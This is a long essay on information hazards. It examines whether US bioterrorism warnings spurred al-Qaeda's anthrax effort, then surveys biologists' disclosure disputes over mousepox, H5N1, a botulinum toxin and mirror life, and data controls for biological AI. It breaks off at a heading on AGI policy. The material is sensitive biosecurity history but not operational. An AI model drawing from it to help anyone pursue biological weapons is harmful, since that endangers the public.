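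The wording of Zawahiri's message doesn't fit a single broadcast very well. He wrote that the enemy had expressed its concerns repeatedly, and he remembered that the weapons were easy to make, whereas Cohen's bag of sugar illustrated how little of one might be needed. He could have picked up the idea from many places. According to the foreword to Leitenberg's monograph, the American government began suggesting around 1990 that terrorist groups were taking up biological weapons, and Leitenberg complains of hype from officials and the media from 1996 onwards. Cohen's appearance is the most memorable of these warnings, which may be why people connect the message to it.

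Whether the warning came from Cohen or from a dozen lesser officials matters little to the general argument, but it changes the practical lesson. If one theatrical broadcast did the damage, officials could avoid the problem by not using props, but if a general climate of concern did it, thousands of people would have had to keep quiet.

### Yogurt

Zawahiri and Atef called their programme al-Zabadi, Arabic for yogurt, and started it with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Midhat Mursi al-Sayyid ‘Umar* (2011) describes it as a chemical weapons programme headed by Abu Khabab, an Egyptian bomb-maker best known for testing chemicals on dogs. Leitenberg also found that the first work was chemical. After several months, Zawahiri considered this early work "wasted effort and money".

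The budget was very small for a weapon that Zawahiri had just compared to a nuclear bomb. Al-Qaeda was short of money, as the complaint about the phone bill suggests, but the figure would also make sense if he believed what he had heard about how simple these weapons were to make.

The search for a specialist also went badly, according to Pita and Gunaratna, who drew partly on interviews with intelligence officers who had worked on the case. In June 1999 another message stressed the need to recruit qualified people from educational institutions. The first recruit was Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a microbiologist at a Pakistani research council, who travelled to Europe that year to gather information and supplies. His letters to Zawahiri, found near Kandahar, mostly describe his failures. He had failed to obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax or a vaccine to protect the people who would work with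 it, and he wanted more money. Leitenberg, who obtained declassified copies of the letters in 2004, adds that Ahmed was unwilling to do any of the laboratory work himself. Zawahiri disliked his results and his attitude, and dismissed him in 2000.

Al-Qaeda turned to Jemaah Islamiyah, an allied group in South-East Asia, for a replacement. The group's operational leader, known as Hambali, introduced Yazid Sufaat to Zawahiri as the man who could lead the biological weapons programme. Sufaat was a former captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps and had a bachelor's degree from a university in California. He spent several months of 2001 at a laboratory in Kandahar, until the American-led invasion in October forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. He moved to Pakistan and then to Indonesia, where a relative of Hambali's who worked in microbiology refused to help him restart the project. Malaysian police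 arrested Sufaat in December 2001, and the government released him seven years later.

A much richer group, the Japanese apocalyptic cult Aum Shinrikyo, had already failed at the same task. It spent about four years trying to make biological weapons before it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It was well equipped, and Japanese law gave it tax exemptions and some protection from official interference because it was a religious organisation. But it obtained only a harmless strain of anthrax used in vaccines, and its attempt to spread this in Tokyo in 1993 came to nothing.

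So what Zawahiri learned from the American warnings was partly wrong. Germs can kill a great many people, but they were not simple weapons for a group like his. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so this case, the best-known example, falls at least partly outside it. Someone worried about such cases could ask officials not to exaggerate the threat, which would be much easier to defend than asking them not to discuss it.

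Leitenberg (2009), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, objects to abstract fear-mongering and asks for threat assessments based on what terrorists can actually do. He does not favour publishing everything. In the same essay he mentions a scientific paper on anthrax that he thinks nobody should have published, and he omits the citation so as not to help anyone find it. He was evidently worried about both data hazards and attention hazards, and addressed the first by withholding information and the second by telling people that the danger was smaller than they thought.

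An exaggerated warning might also lead an enemy to waste effort, as Japan did on germ weapons. But al-Qaeda lost only a few thousand dollars and some of Zawahiri's attention, which was not enough to disrupt its plans to hijack aircraft.

### Whether al-Qaeda ever had a dangerous strain

The case would look more serious if al-Qaeda had come close to a weapon. In March 2005 the Silberman-Robb commission, a presidential commission on American intelligence, reported that al-Qaeda had come closer than analysts previously thought. In a passage Leitenberg quotes, the commission described an extensive and well-organised programme at several sites. It said that intelligence reports supported the hypothesis that al-Qaeda had acquired several biological agents, "possibly as early as 1999". It also cited reports that al-Qaeda had isolated what the commission called Agent X, almost certainly anthrax.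 But it added that questions remained about how reliable these reports were.

Leitenberg doubted the claim in 2005, and by 2009 he had concluded that it appeared incorrect. The captured papers he had seen suggested that al-Qaeda had neither obtained cultures nor begun laboratory work. Hambali told interrogators that Sufaat had been unable to get a pathogenic strain. When Leitenberg asked, a member of the commission said that people should be no less sceptical of this intelligence than of the American government's earlier allegations of an Iraqi biological weapons programme.

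Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, still states without qualification that Ahmed and Sufaat set up a laboratory and "obtained anthrax strains", and that only the American invasion stopped them. Her source is a news report from January 2010. Her statement may be compatible with Leitenberg's account, because he accepts that a vaccine strain was available to the group in Afghanistan. But that strain was harmless, as Aum had discovered.

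Leitenberg's case is stronger on the public evidence, since the recruit's letters and the later interrogations agree. The commission relied on classified reports that he had not seen, so he could be wrong. Even if he is, nobody has shown that al-Qaeda could have turned a culture into a weapon, which has proved difficult even for states.

### What al-Qaeda wanted before the warnings

Leitenberg made the strongest form of the causal claim in his 2009 essay. He wrote that the overheated American discussion of bioterrorism had "specifically provoked" al-Qaeda's efforts, and cited Zawahiri's message as evidence. He added that if terrorists ever carry out a successful biological attack, much of the blame will lie with the people who kept explaining to them how useful such a weapon would be. His title echoes the terrorism expert Bruce Hoffman, who had called bioterrorism "a kind of self-fulfilling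 prophecy", but Hoffman meant that the issue had become a source of funding in Washington and was now self-sustaining.

However, al-Qaeda had wanted weapons of mass destruction for years. Wesley (2005), in *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan*, recounts the testimony of Jamal al-Fadl, a defector, at an American trial in 2001. Al-Fadl said that he had helped al-Qaeda negotiate for uranium in Sudan in late 1993 or early 1994. He had arranged a price of $1.5 million but did not know what happened afterwards. Harmouch reports that al-Qaeda paid the money and that a test in Cyprus showed the uranium to be genuine, while Wesley thinks swindlers cheated the group on several such deals. Even if the purchase failed, the negotiation shows that al-Qaeda wanted such weapons well before Cohen went on television.

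According to Wesley, al-Qaeda was preoccupied with getting a nuclear deterrent until 1999 and set up a biological programme around that year, perhaps because the nuclear effort had stalled. This fits Zawahiri's account fairly well. He wrote that the Americans had drawn al-Qaeda's attention to a particular means of killing on a large scale, not that they had given it the wish to do so. A shortlist of methods is useful to a group that already has that wish.

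Pita and Gunaratna report that when al-Qaeda formalised its structure in the early 1990s, it included a committee for weapons of mass destruction under the military committee. Its head, Ali al-Bakri, was a chemist by training, but another al-Qaeda leader later called him its "nuclear chief". If the committee dealt only with nuclear weapons, its existence doesn't contradict what Zawahiri wrote. If it also dealt with chemical weapons, whether it contradicts him depends on what he meant by "these weapons".

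Leitenberg inserts "biological weapons" in square brackets when he quotes the sentence, whereas Peter Bergen, in a book that the website 911plus quotes, inserts "chemical and biological". Bergen's reading is probably right, since Zawahiri asked Atef for a book on chemical warfare as well as books on germs, and the programme began with chemicals. But this reading makes the sentence harder to believe, because Aum's sarin attack had been news around the world four years earlier, and a group with al-Qaeda's interests probably didn't need an American official to tell it about chemical weapons.

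George Tenet, director of the CIA from 1997 to 2004, thought that Aum's attack had interested al-Qaeda in weapons of mass destruction, according to Pita and Gunaratna, who cite his memoirs. That cannot be true of nuclear weapons if al-Fadl was telling the truth, but it could well be true of chemical and biological ones. The attack also complicates the comparison between American warnings and al-Qaeda's actions. The foreword to Leitenberg's monograph lists it, and the discovery that the cult had worked on germs, among the main reasons Americans came to worry about biological weapons. If the same event alarmed Americans and inspired the group, the warnings and al-Qaeda's interest would have grown together even if neither affected the other. A more discreet American government also could not have hidden the attack in Tokyo.

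Critics of the causal claim can also cite bin Laden's statement in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty. He made it before Zawahiri wrote to Atef, so the programme may have resulted partly from bin Laden's known wishes as well as from Zawahiri's reading. The statement is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because it came after Cohen's broadcast and several years of other warnings.

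People who have studied al-Qaeda disagree about how much it wanted these weapons. Mowatt-Larssen, who led the American government's efforts after 2001 to find out what al-Qaeda possessed, argues in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010) that its leaders patiently pursued nuclear weapons and anthrax for an attack on the scale of 9/11, and that Zawahiri ran the anthrax project personally. He also reports that Zawahiri cancelled a planned cyanide attack on the New York subway in favour of "something better". Others argue that al-Qaeda's interest was always fairly low, that most of its efforts went into crude and easily available materials, and that its members at every level preferred guns and explosives. The small budget of the yogurt programme supports this second view.

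Either view makes the American warnings look less important. If Mowatt-Larssen is right, a group so determined to obtain a weapon of mass destruction would probably have pursued biological weapons without the warnings, though perhaps later. If al-Qaeda was never very interested, the warnings may have prompted Zawahiri to try, but he did not try very hard.

Most likely, al-Qaeda already wanted a weapon of mass destruction, Aum had shown what a small group might attempt, and American warnings helped convince Zawahiri that biological weapons in particular were practical. "Provoked" is therefore too strong a word, but there is no good reason to dismiss Zawahiri's written statement to Atef that the warnings had an effect.

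### How one sentence became a fact

Writers have strengthened Zawahiri's claim as they repeated it. In 1999 he wrote that the enemy drew al-Qaeda's attention to some weapons. In 2005 Leitenberg specified that the weapons were biological and the enemy was Cohen. In a 2009 essay, Leitenberg wrote that American discussion provoked al-Qaeda's whole biological effort. In 2018 Lewis and colleagues, who went on to propose rules for handling dangerous findings, wrote that American concern over bioterrorism "prompted Al-Qaeda to commence its own bioterror program". The same sentence includes their claim about Japan and the Geneva Protocol. They did not mention that others had suggested Aum, the uranium deal or bin Laden's own views as alternative explanations.

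Lewis and colleagues cite a profile of Zawahiri by the journalist Lawrence Wright, not Leitenberg. *The New Yorker* published the profile in September 2002, nine months after Cullison and a colleague first wrote about the computer in the *Wall Street Journal*. So the claim seems to have lost qualifications more than once, as people repeated it for different reasons. Lewis and colleagues wanted a quick illustration of how openness can backfire, and many qualifications would have spoiled it.

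Leitenberg had a larger stake in the claim. He had written about biological weapons for nearly forty years, and a Carnegie Endowment summary of his work quotes his view that the risk of bioterrorism had been "systematically and deliberately exaggerated". He could use Zawahiri's message to argue that the exaggeration was dangerous as well as wasteful. This doesn't make him wrong. He was careful about most of the evidence on al-Qaeda, often more so than the officials he criticised. But he was much more sceptical of the claim that al-Qaeda had a dangerous strain than of the claim that Cohen had inspired the group.

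The uranium story changed in a similar way, from al-Fadl arranging a price to al-Qaeda completing a purchase. That change makes al-Qaeda look more dangerous, while the change to Zawahiri's sentence makes al-Qaeda's enemies look more foolish. A reader who saw only the final version of either claim would not know how little evidence there was for it.

### Hoaxes, plots and the groups that took no notice

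A single message cannot show how often warnings have this effect. That requires counts of what terrorists did before and after the warnings, and hoaxes are the most numerous acts to count. Leitenberg reviewed five databases of chemical and biological incidents that together cover nearly the whole twentieth century. All of them recorded very few real incidents compared with hoaxes, and he blamed the hoaxes on hype from the administration and the media since 1996. If he is right, anthrax threats in the United States should have multiplied in 1998, the year after Cohen's broadcast. However, he gives no annual figures, so his account does not show whether hoaxes followed the warnings or merely happened in the same decade.

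Even a sharp rise in 1998 would be difficult to interpret. Police who have just heard that anthrax could kill half a city will record threats they might once have ignored. Hoaxers also copy each other. Leitenberg reports that hoaxes worldwide ran into the tens of thousands after somebody mailed real anthrax to American politicians and journalists in the autumn of 2001. This is good evidence that publicity affects what people threaten, but much weaker evidence about what they will try to make, because a hoaxer only needs to know what other people fear.

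Real attempts would be a better test, but there have been very few of them. Leitenberg counted just four significant attempts by anyone other than a state to obtain or use pathogens:

| Who | When | Could American warnings have started it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Rajneesh cult, which put salmonella on food in Oregon | 1984 | No, it came years too early |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 1990–94 | Unlikely, since it began before the warnings became loud |
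| Al-Qaeda | 1999–2001 | Yes, at least in part |
| The sender of the anthrax letters | 2001 | Unlikely to have needed them |

In 2008 the FBI announced that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had spent 27 years at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters. His work would have taught him about anthrax without any public warnings. Al-Qaeda is therefore the only one of the four that such warnings could easily have prompted. Four cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that people can turn to biological weapons without encouragement from officials.

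Evidence about groups that heard the warnings and did nothing would also help. Leitenberg describes two collections of case studies, 28 cases in all, about groups and individuals with a real or alleged interest in chemical and biological weapons. John Parachini, who edited one of them, concluded that the most important factors were the outlook of a group's leaders, the constraints on them, opportunity, and technical ability. Several famous cases turned out never to have happened. Another terrorism specialist, Yoram Schweitzer, thought that many groups hold back because they depend on a state, fear losing their supporters at home or abroad, or worry about their own survival. The Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka had the same access to Cohen's broadcast as anyone else, and like al-Qaeda they actively recruited graduates and were inventive in their methods, but they showed no interest in biological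 weapons.

Events after 2001 fit poorly with Leitenberg's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy. American officials talked about bioterrorism more than ever, and by his own reckoning the government authorised $57 billion for biodefence over the next seven years. Yet he wrote in 2009 that there was no public sign that al-Qaeda had resumed its work or that any other international terrorist group had started. He could reply that al-Qaeda had lost its sanctuary and many of its leaders, which would have stopped many projects however attractive they seemed. Harmouch gives a similar explanation for why al-Qaeda never carried out such an attack, and she cites al-Qaeda books from 2022 and 2023 that still call for weapons of mass destruction. But if counterterrorism can offset so much publicity, the publicity is less powerful than "self-fulfilling" suggests.

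A deeper problem is selection bias, because a warning leaves a message behind only if it interests a terrorist enough to write one, and that message may become famous if he loses his computer. Suppose fifty hostile groups hear the same warnings and one of them starts a weapons programme. Perhaps the warnings raised each group's chance of starting one from zero to 2%, in which case the programme would not have happened without them. Or perhaps they raised it from 1.9% to 2%, in which case the programme would almost certainly have happened anyway. The group's leader might write the same sentence in either case, since he remembers where he heard about the weapon but cannot know where he would have heard about it otherwise.

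Selection also hides evidence that warnings did harm. Groups that learned something from a warning may have kept their reasons to themselves or burned the papers, and Zawahiri's reasons came to light only because of a theft and a chance sale. The benefits of warnings are also hard to find, because a terrorist who gives up on a plan after his target improves its defences is unlikely to record the warning that led to the improvements. Historians could make some progress by going through the captured papers of groups that never sought biological weapons, since evidence that a leader had seen Cohen's bag of sugar and dismissed it as nonsense would be just as informative as Zawahiri's case.

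## How biologists learned to handle dangerous findings, 2001 to 2026

While al-Qaeda was looking for a microbiologist, biologists with no hostile intentions were getting results that some of their colleagues thought they should have kept to themselves. Biologists normally published their findings. Under a 1985 American directive, the products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and Germany's constitution protects freedom of research. Governments could make exceptions by classifying work or applying export controls, but Lewis and colleagues note that critics have called both inappropriate for biology. Many results are dual use, and they often build on others that are already public.

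### Mousepox

In 2001 Australian researchers who were looking for a way to control mouse populations published an unwelcome discovery. A mousepox virus they had genetically modified killed mice that had been vaccinated against the ordinary one. Mousepox is related to smallpox, which killed more people in the twentieth century than war did. Smallpox no longer circulates, but someone who brought it back might be able to give it the same resistance to vaccines.

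The Australian government decided that publishing was safer, because another team might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it could do. Others thought information about manipulating smallpox could only endanger the public. Another group at the same institution argued that anyone could have predicted the result, so the team should never have done the experiment. Some security experts were grateful for the paper because it suggested that vaccine alone would not be enough against smallpox and prompted work on drugs.

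If the result was predictable, a competent enemy would have learned very little from the paper, which weakens the case for having kept it secret, though an incompetent one may still have learned a good deal. Lewis and colleagues take the danger seriously because the worst case, a release of vaccine-resistant smallpox, would threaten civilisation. They think disclosing such a result, even to raise the alarm, may require a stronger justification.

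Stories also circulated about researchers who got a surprising and possibly hazardous result, threw out their virus stocks and published nothing. Withholding the result would keep it from terrorists, but it would also keep it from other careful researchers, who might then repeat the accident. Nobody knows how often this happened, so we can't say whether it worked.

### Bird flu and the advisory board

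In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his group had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals in the laboratory. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. H5N1 seldom infects people, but the World Health Organization counted 454 deaths among 860 confirmed cases between 2003 and 2018, or about 53%. Lewis and colleagues give 58%. Mild cases often go unconfirmed, so the true rate is probably lower. Even so, the 1918 influenza killed at least 50 million people with a fatality rate of about 2.5%.

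The American government had funded the work, and the papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government. The board recommended against publishing them as they stood. Influenza researchers paused similar experiments, and the Dutch government tried to use export controls. Then the board changed its mind. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) cites a *Nature* news report of 30 March 2012 on the board's revised position. The government's first policy for overseeing dual-use research is dated the day before that report. Both papers appeared in full later that year.

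Each side had a good argument. Opponents thought publishing the genetic sequences would make it much easier for someone to create a dangerous strain. Supporters replied that people monitoring bird flu needed to know which mutations to look for, since all of them already existed in wild strains, though not together. Lewis and colleagues treat nature itself as one of the bad actors here, because withholding information that could help a terrorist also hinders the people who track the wild virus.

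The board also gave its advice at nearly the worst possible time. The experiments were finished, a conference had heard about one of them, and everyone in the field knew the result was possible. In Bostrom's terms, it was too late to contain the idea hazard, and the board could only argue about the data hazard. The argument also created an attention hazard, and Lewis and colleagues warn that such public disputes may reward researchers who want notoriety or citations.

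The American government responded with more rules. Atanda and colleagues at the RAND Corporation list seven federal policies on dual-use research between March 2012 and May 2025. In 2023 the advisory board said that the patchwork of policies then in force covered only a small fraction of the relevant work. The review process also applies only to federally funded research. Atanda and colleagues cite critics who say that the board was supposed to give scientists technical help on difficult cases, but that officials seldom consulted it and that it has given none since the H5N1 controversy.

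### The toxin that an existing antitoxin could treat

In 2013 researchers voluntarily withheld the genetic sequence of what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin, the nerve poison that causes botulism. They reported that the sequence differed substantially from those of the seven known types, and that the antitoxins for those types did not neutralise the new toxin. They asked the journal to let them publish without putting the sequence in a public database, where someone might use it to make the toxin. The journal agreed because nobody had yet developed an antitoxin for it.

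Restricting access to the sequence and the toxin limited the number of laboratories that could work on an antitoxin or check whether one was needed, even though it looked like a model of responsible conduct. Other laboratories later obtained strains of the bacterium and contradicted both findings. Their paper, published about two years after the original ones, showed that the toxin was a hybrid with parts resembling two known types, and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The original researchers had justified secrecy by the lack of a treatment, but the secrecy probably delayed the discovery that an existing treatment worked.

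The microbiologist Paul Keim wrote in a commentary on the reassessment that scientists have a duty to let others counter a potential harm. He added that it is unethical to impede competitors "for personal, professional, or commercial motives". An outsider cannot easily tell whether a researcher who withholds data is protecting the public or keeping a lead over rivals, and the researcher may not be sure either.

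Lewis and colleagues judge that at least limited disclosure might have been better in this case. The worst outcome was a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, since even states had struggled to spread very lethal toxins over large numbers of people. The obvious compromise would have been to give the sequence promptly to a few laboratories able to test antitoxins, which could have checked whether the alarm was justified while the sequence stayed out of public databases.

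### Who learns what from publication

Lewis and four colleagues drew three principles from these disputes. Most of the five worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom had drafted his typology. They argued that the right amount of disclosure depends on both the information and who is likely to use it, and they rejected treating each case as a choice between openness and secrecy.

Lewis and colleagues' first principle is to foresee the hazard before doing the work. American policy at the time covered seven kinds of experiment on listed organisms, so a dangerous project could easily fall outside it. They suggested asking how much a result would add to what is already available. If an attacker needs several pieces of information, the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous, and it may be a laboratory skill rather than an experimental result. Information is also more dangerous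 if it can substitute for something the attacker lacks, such as money or equipment. The danger can grow over time, because a genetic sequence that nobody can use today may become usable when the cost of making DNA falls.

Lewis and colleagues also hold that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating a catastrophe does more harm than overestimating it. In the toxin case, however, caution preserved the uncertainty that had made people cautious. Lewis and colleagues partly answer this problem by adding that information which clarifies the size of a hazard is very valuable, but a researcher may have to release some of the hazardous information to get it.

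The second principle is to work out how much the information would help good and bad actors in the scenarios that matter most. The third is to disclose it in the way that most disadvantages bad actors. Journals or databases might verify who is asking for sensitive data. Authors might publish a result without pointing out how someone could misuse it, or write in jargon that only professionals understand. They might also rely on the difficulty of learning practical laboratory skills from scientific papers. Lewis and colleagues concede that these barriers may weaken as science becomes more accessible.

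They also give a rule for facts that are easy to discover. Such facts can be shared widely if the likely bad actors are few and highly sophisticated, because good actors may benefit and the bad ones probably know the facts already or will soon find them. But publicising them can be risky when the likely bad actors are numerous and unskilled, since many of them would never have found the facts on their own.

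The danger of publishing a fact depends heavily on how many bad actors there are and how skilled they are. Suppose *N* hostile people or groups want to know the fact, and each has a chance *p* of finding it without help. Publishing it adds about *N* × (1 − *p*) to the number who know. With three hostile governments that each have a 95% chance of finding it, publication adds 0.15 on average. With a thousand amateurs who each have a 1% chance, it adds 990. Even if only one amateur in a thousand could use the fact, publication would add about one capable attacker, over six times as many as it adds among the governments.

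The numbers are invented, and they leave out how much harm each attacker could do. A government with a germ weapon is more dangerous than an amateur with one, so adding an average of 0.15 governments might still be the larger danger. The rule also doesn't cover facts that are hard to discover. If each government had only a 20% chance of finding the fact, publication would add 2.4 governments on average. Zawahiri's group, which by his own account learned from its enemies' worries, was closer to the amateurs in skill but had more money and patience than most of them.

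Atanda and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a set of forms for RAND's own biosecurity research. A researcher completes a form that takes less than half an hour before submitting a proposal, and a longer one within eight weeks of starting the project or by its midpoint, whichever comes first. The researcher repeats both at the end, in case the project has produced an unexpected hazard. Scores for likelihood and impact place the work in a risk category, and the managers, sometimes with an independent reviewer, can ask the researcher to leave out methods or data, or to stop the work.

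The main advantage of this is that the decision comes much earlier than the advisory board's decision on H5N1 did. Atanda and colleagues are less careful with their examples. To show the dangers of unrestricted publication, they repeat the doubtful claim that al-Qaeda was culturing anthrax.

### Going public about mirror life

The largest test of these ideas so far concerns mirror life, hypothetical life built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. Many biological molecules could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known life uses one form to build its DNA and the other to build its proteins. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so the immune systems of people, animals and plants might largely fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it.

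In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants for work towards synthetic mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that in the same year the foundation Open Philanthropy began funding the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt to study biosecurity, including the risks of mirror life.

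James Smith, who helped coordinate the group that eventually raised the alarm about mirror bacteria, described its work in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The group began to form around mid-2024, with members from China, Japan, Europe and the United States. One member, John Glass, had attended the workshop where the mirror-cell project began, and recalled that everyone there thought it sounded like a cool idea. No immunologists or ecologists had attended. The new group recruited both and asked them to find a flaw in the argument that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. They could not find one that ruled out catastrophe.

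The group went public in *Science* in December 2024 with *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues). The paper said that mirror bacteria might cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, and that the ability to make them was probably at least a decade away. It recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, and that funders refuse to support attempts to do so, unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not extraordinary. It proposed no new restrictions on making most mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. The 38 authors had kept the matter fairly quiet until they agreed on what to say, marking every page of the manuscript "Confidential: Not for Further Circulation".

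The technical report that accompanied the article on mirror bacteria began by acknowledging that publication would draw attention to a potentially destructive development, and that publicity is not always the best way to deal with a threat. It then gave two reasons to publish. First, well-meaning scientists would probably create mirror bacteria eventually if nobody objected. Second, anyone who wanted to misuse them would, for now, need many skilled people, a large budget and years of work. A warning might interest someone who wanted to cause a catastrophe, but it would give them little practical help, and it would stop legitimate laboratories from unknowingly doing the hard parts for them.

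The public warning about mirror life fits the principles of Lewis and colleagues well. Bad actors could learn from it that a weapon might be possible, but they still lacked the science to make one. The people most able to develop that science were well-meaning researchers who would stop if they knew the danger, and there were too many of them, in too many countries, to tell privately. Scientists had also mentioned the risks in passing in print for decades. In a letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a RAND scientist put the policy bluntly, writing that the way to stop people who want a catastrophe "is to not do their work for them".

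The Carnegie Endowment (2025) added that mirror bacteria differ from nuclear weapons in two ways that favour an early warning. Nobody has made them, and by most accounts they would bring little benefit, whereas a nuclear weapon gave its owner a strategic advantage. Few governments or companies would therefore respond to the warning by trying to make them. The exception is a government that thinks it could control the bacteria as a weapon. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) take this motive seriously in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*.

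### Critics of the warning

Most published critics have argued that the danger is exaggerated or remote, not that the group should have kept quiet. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China who makes mirror-image molecules, told Ornes that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* reports another objection from the chemical biologist Ratmir Derda, who noted that human bodies already detect some mirror-image sugars and so are not completely unprepared.

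Zhu's objection matters less than it seems, because the group also thought mirror bacteria were a long way off and wanted to act before anyone could make them. Smith told 80,000 Hours that most synthetic biologists expect them in 10 to 30 years, although a few expect them much sooner. Derda's point bears more directly on the danger. Smith would reply that immune defences depend on one another, so a few that still work may not save the patient. People born with a defect in a single important part of the immune system often die in childhood.

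The harder dispute is about where to stop. Many steps towards a mirror cell are useful in themselves, and Zhu argues that one of them, a mirror version of the cell's protein-making machinery, could greatly speed up drug discovery. Smith admits that nobody knows how close this would bring anyone to a living mirror cell. Most scientists can easily accept a warning about the final product, since hardly anyone now wants to make it, but restrictions on the earlier steps would force some laboratories to give up projects.

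The RAND letter argues for a gap so wide that outlaws could not cross it, even if that means losing some beneficial research. In a companion letter, a University of Minnesota biologist who had worked on mirror cells wrote that scientists had been lucky to catch the problem. She was already doing biosafety work and still missed the danger until others showed her evidence from outside her field. Her experience is also an argument against relying on private discretion, since researchers cannot avoid a danger they haven't noticed.

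### Results by 2026

The warning changed scientific opinion quickly. At a February 2025 meeting marking fifty years since the Asilomar conference, where biologists had agreed on guidelines for genetic engineering, nearly 100 people signed a statement against creating mirror life if the risks were as bad as they seemed. Smith also reports that a German expert committee endorsed the analysis and that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders said they would not pay for attempts to create mirror life, and that the scientists who issued the warning believed nobody was still actively trying.

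Governments moved more slowly. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, July 2026) reported that governments had not yet set out policy responses and that few people outside specialist circles had heard of the problem. Nineteen months of publicity had therefore produced a strong norm among scientists, but little that would bind someone who ignored it. No one can yet say whether the warning has interested a hostile group in mirror life. Such a group would have no reason to announce its interest, and the technical barriers would hide it for years.

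Kalra and colleagues, writing in the same month, called secrecy about mirror life "infeasible and destabilizing" because the materials and skills are spread around the world. They want the United States to share risk assessments with China and promise not to develop mirror life, even if it suspects someone else is doing so. But they also advise great caution about statements that could create mistrust or start a competition. For example, a government that announced it was studying mirror life for defence might frighten a rival as much as the interwar programmes did. Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons suggests that the promise may also need a way to verify it.

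Detection would help with that and with an outbreak. Many standard tests rely on molecules that would not work on mirror DNA, and the group had recommended researching alternatives without making any mirror bacteria. In November 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported on a possible way to detect mirror life.

### Data for biological AI

AI has made some older precautions less reliable. Lewis and colleagues suggested that jargon and unwritten laboratory skills could protect a dangerous result from amateurs, but a chatbot can explain jargon and help with some troubleshooting. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which reports on a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, says that general-purpose models may let more people attempt dangerous work, while specialised biological models may let experts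 attempt things they could not do before. Some participants cautioned that the variability of experiments and the need for practical skills still limit both effects.

A biological AI model learns from data such as genetic sequences and protein structures, so restricting that data is one way to limit what it can do. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues explain that the need for functional data, which record what a gene or protein does, remains a barrier to better models. By the reasoning of Lewis and colleagues, new functional data on dangerous pathogens are therefore the most important to guard. Sequences that have been public for decades are much harder to restrict, although developers can still leave them out of a model's training data.

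But data controls could repeat the mistake made with the toxin, because a model trained without data on a dangerous virus is also less useful to someone designing a vaccine. Restricting access to the data, with exceptions for laboratories that need them, would do less damage than deleting them. Pannu and colleagues warn that attempts to restrict scientific information face serious practical and legal difficulties, and they put more weight on testing models before release. They want the tests to focus on abilities that could help cause a pandemic rather than on lists of particular germs. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report very large models trained mainly on biological sequences, but the government revoked it in January 2025.

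The experts at the 2025 meeting favoured several layers of defence. The first would limit access to hazardous information or AI capabilities, with stricter conditions for riskier ones. Companies that make DNA would screen their orders, so that someone who got past the first layer would still have trouble obtaining the material. Several participants also wanted general findings from safety tests to be public and sensitive details to be shared only with selected people.

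That is selective disclosure, which is closer than silence to what biologists have generally done since 2001. They have usually told the public that a danger exists and argued about how much detail to include. Silence about a danger seems to have been rare, although a count of such cases would miss the researchers who threw out their virus stocks.

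## How the reasoning reached AGI policy, 2009 to 2022

Most of Lewis and colleagues worked on their principles for biologists at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom directed. Others there had been studying races to build AI. Anders Sandberg worked on both subjects. He co-wrote the principles with Lewis and helped write the paper that named the unilateralist's curse. In their paper on AI races, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman thanked him for helpful discussions. The institute lasted from 2005 to 2024 (Sandberg, 2024, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*).

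AI researchers and biologists at the Future of Humanity Institute both followed Bostrom's typology of information hazards, which he drafted in 2009 and whose main example of an attention hazard was biological. The institute issued its papers on AI races and on the unilateralist's curse in 2013. The three papers on biological risk that Conn (2017) describes in *The Future of Humanity Institute Releases Three Papers on Biorisks* came out in 2017, and the principles for biologists in 2018. The people writing about AI in 2013 therefore could not have copied their reasoning from this later work in biology.

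The document that comes closest to linking the two fields is a grant report. The European Research Council funded some of Bostrom's work on AI through a project on catastrophic threats. *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, which covers the year to March 2021 and appears in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists the project's three case studies: information hazards, dual-use biotechnology, and automation and machine intelligence. The researchers hoped to produce better guidance on speculative dangers than the precautionary principle gives. They also planned a framework for institutes like their own, which might come across hazardous information while studying disasters. The report shows that one grant funded work on both biology and AI, but it doesn't show anyone arguing from one to the other.

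### Tomasik's two conversations

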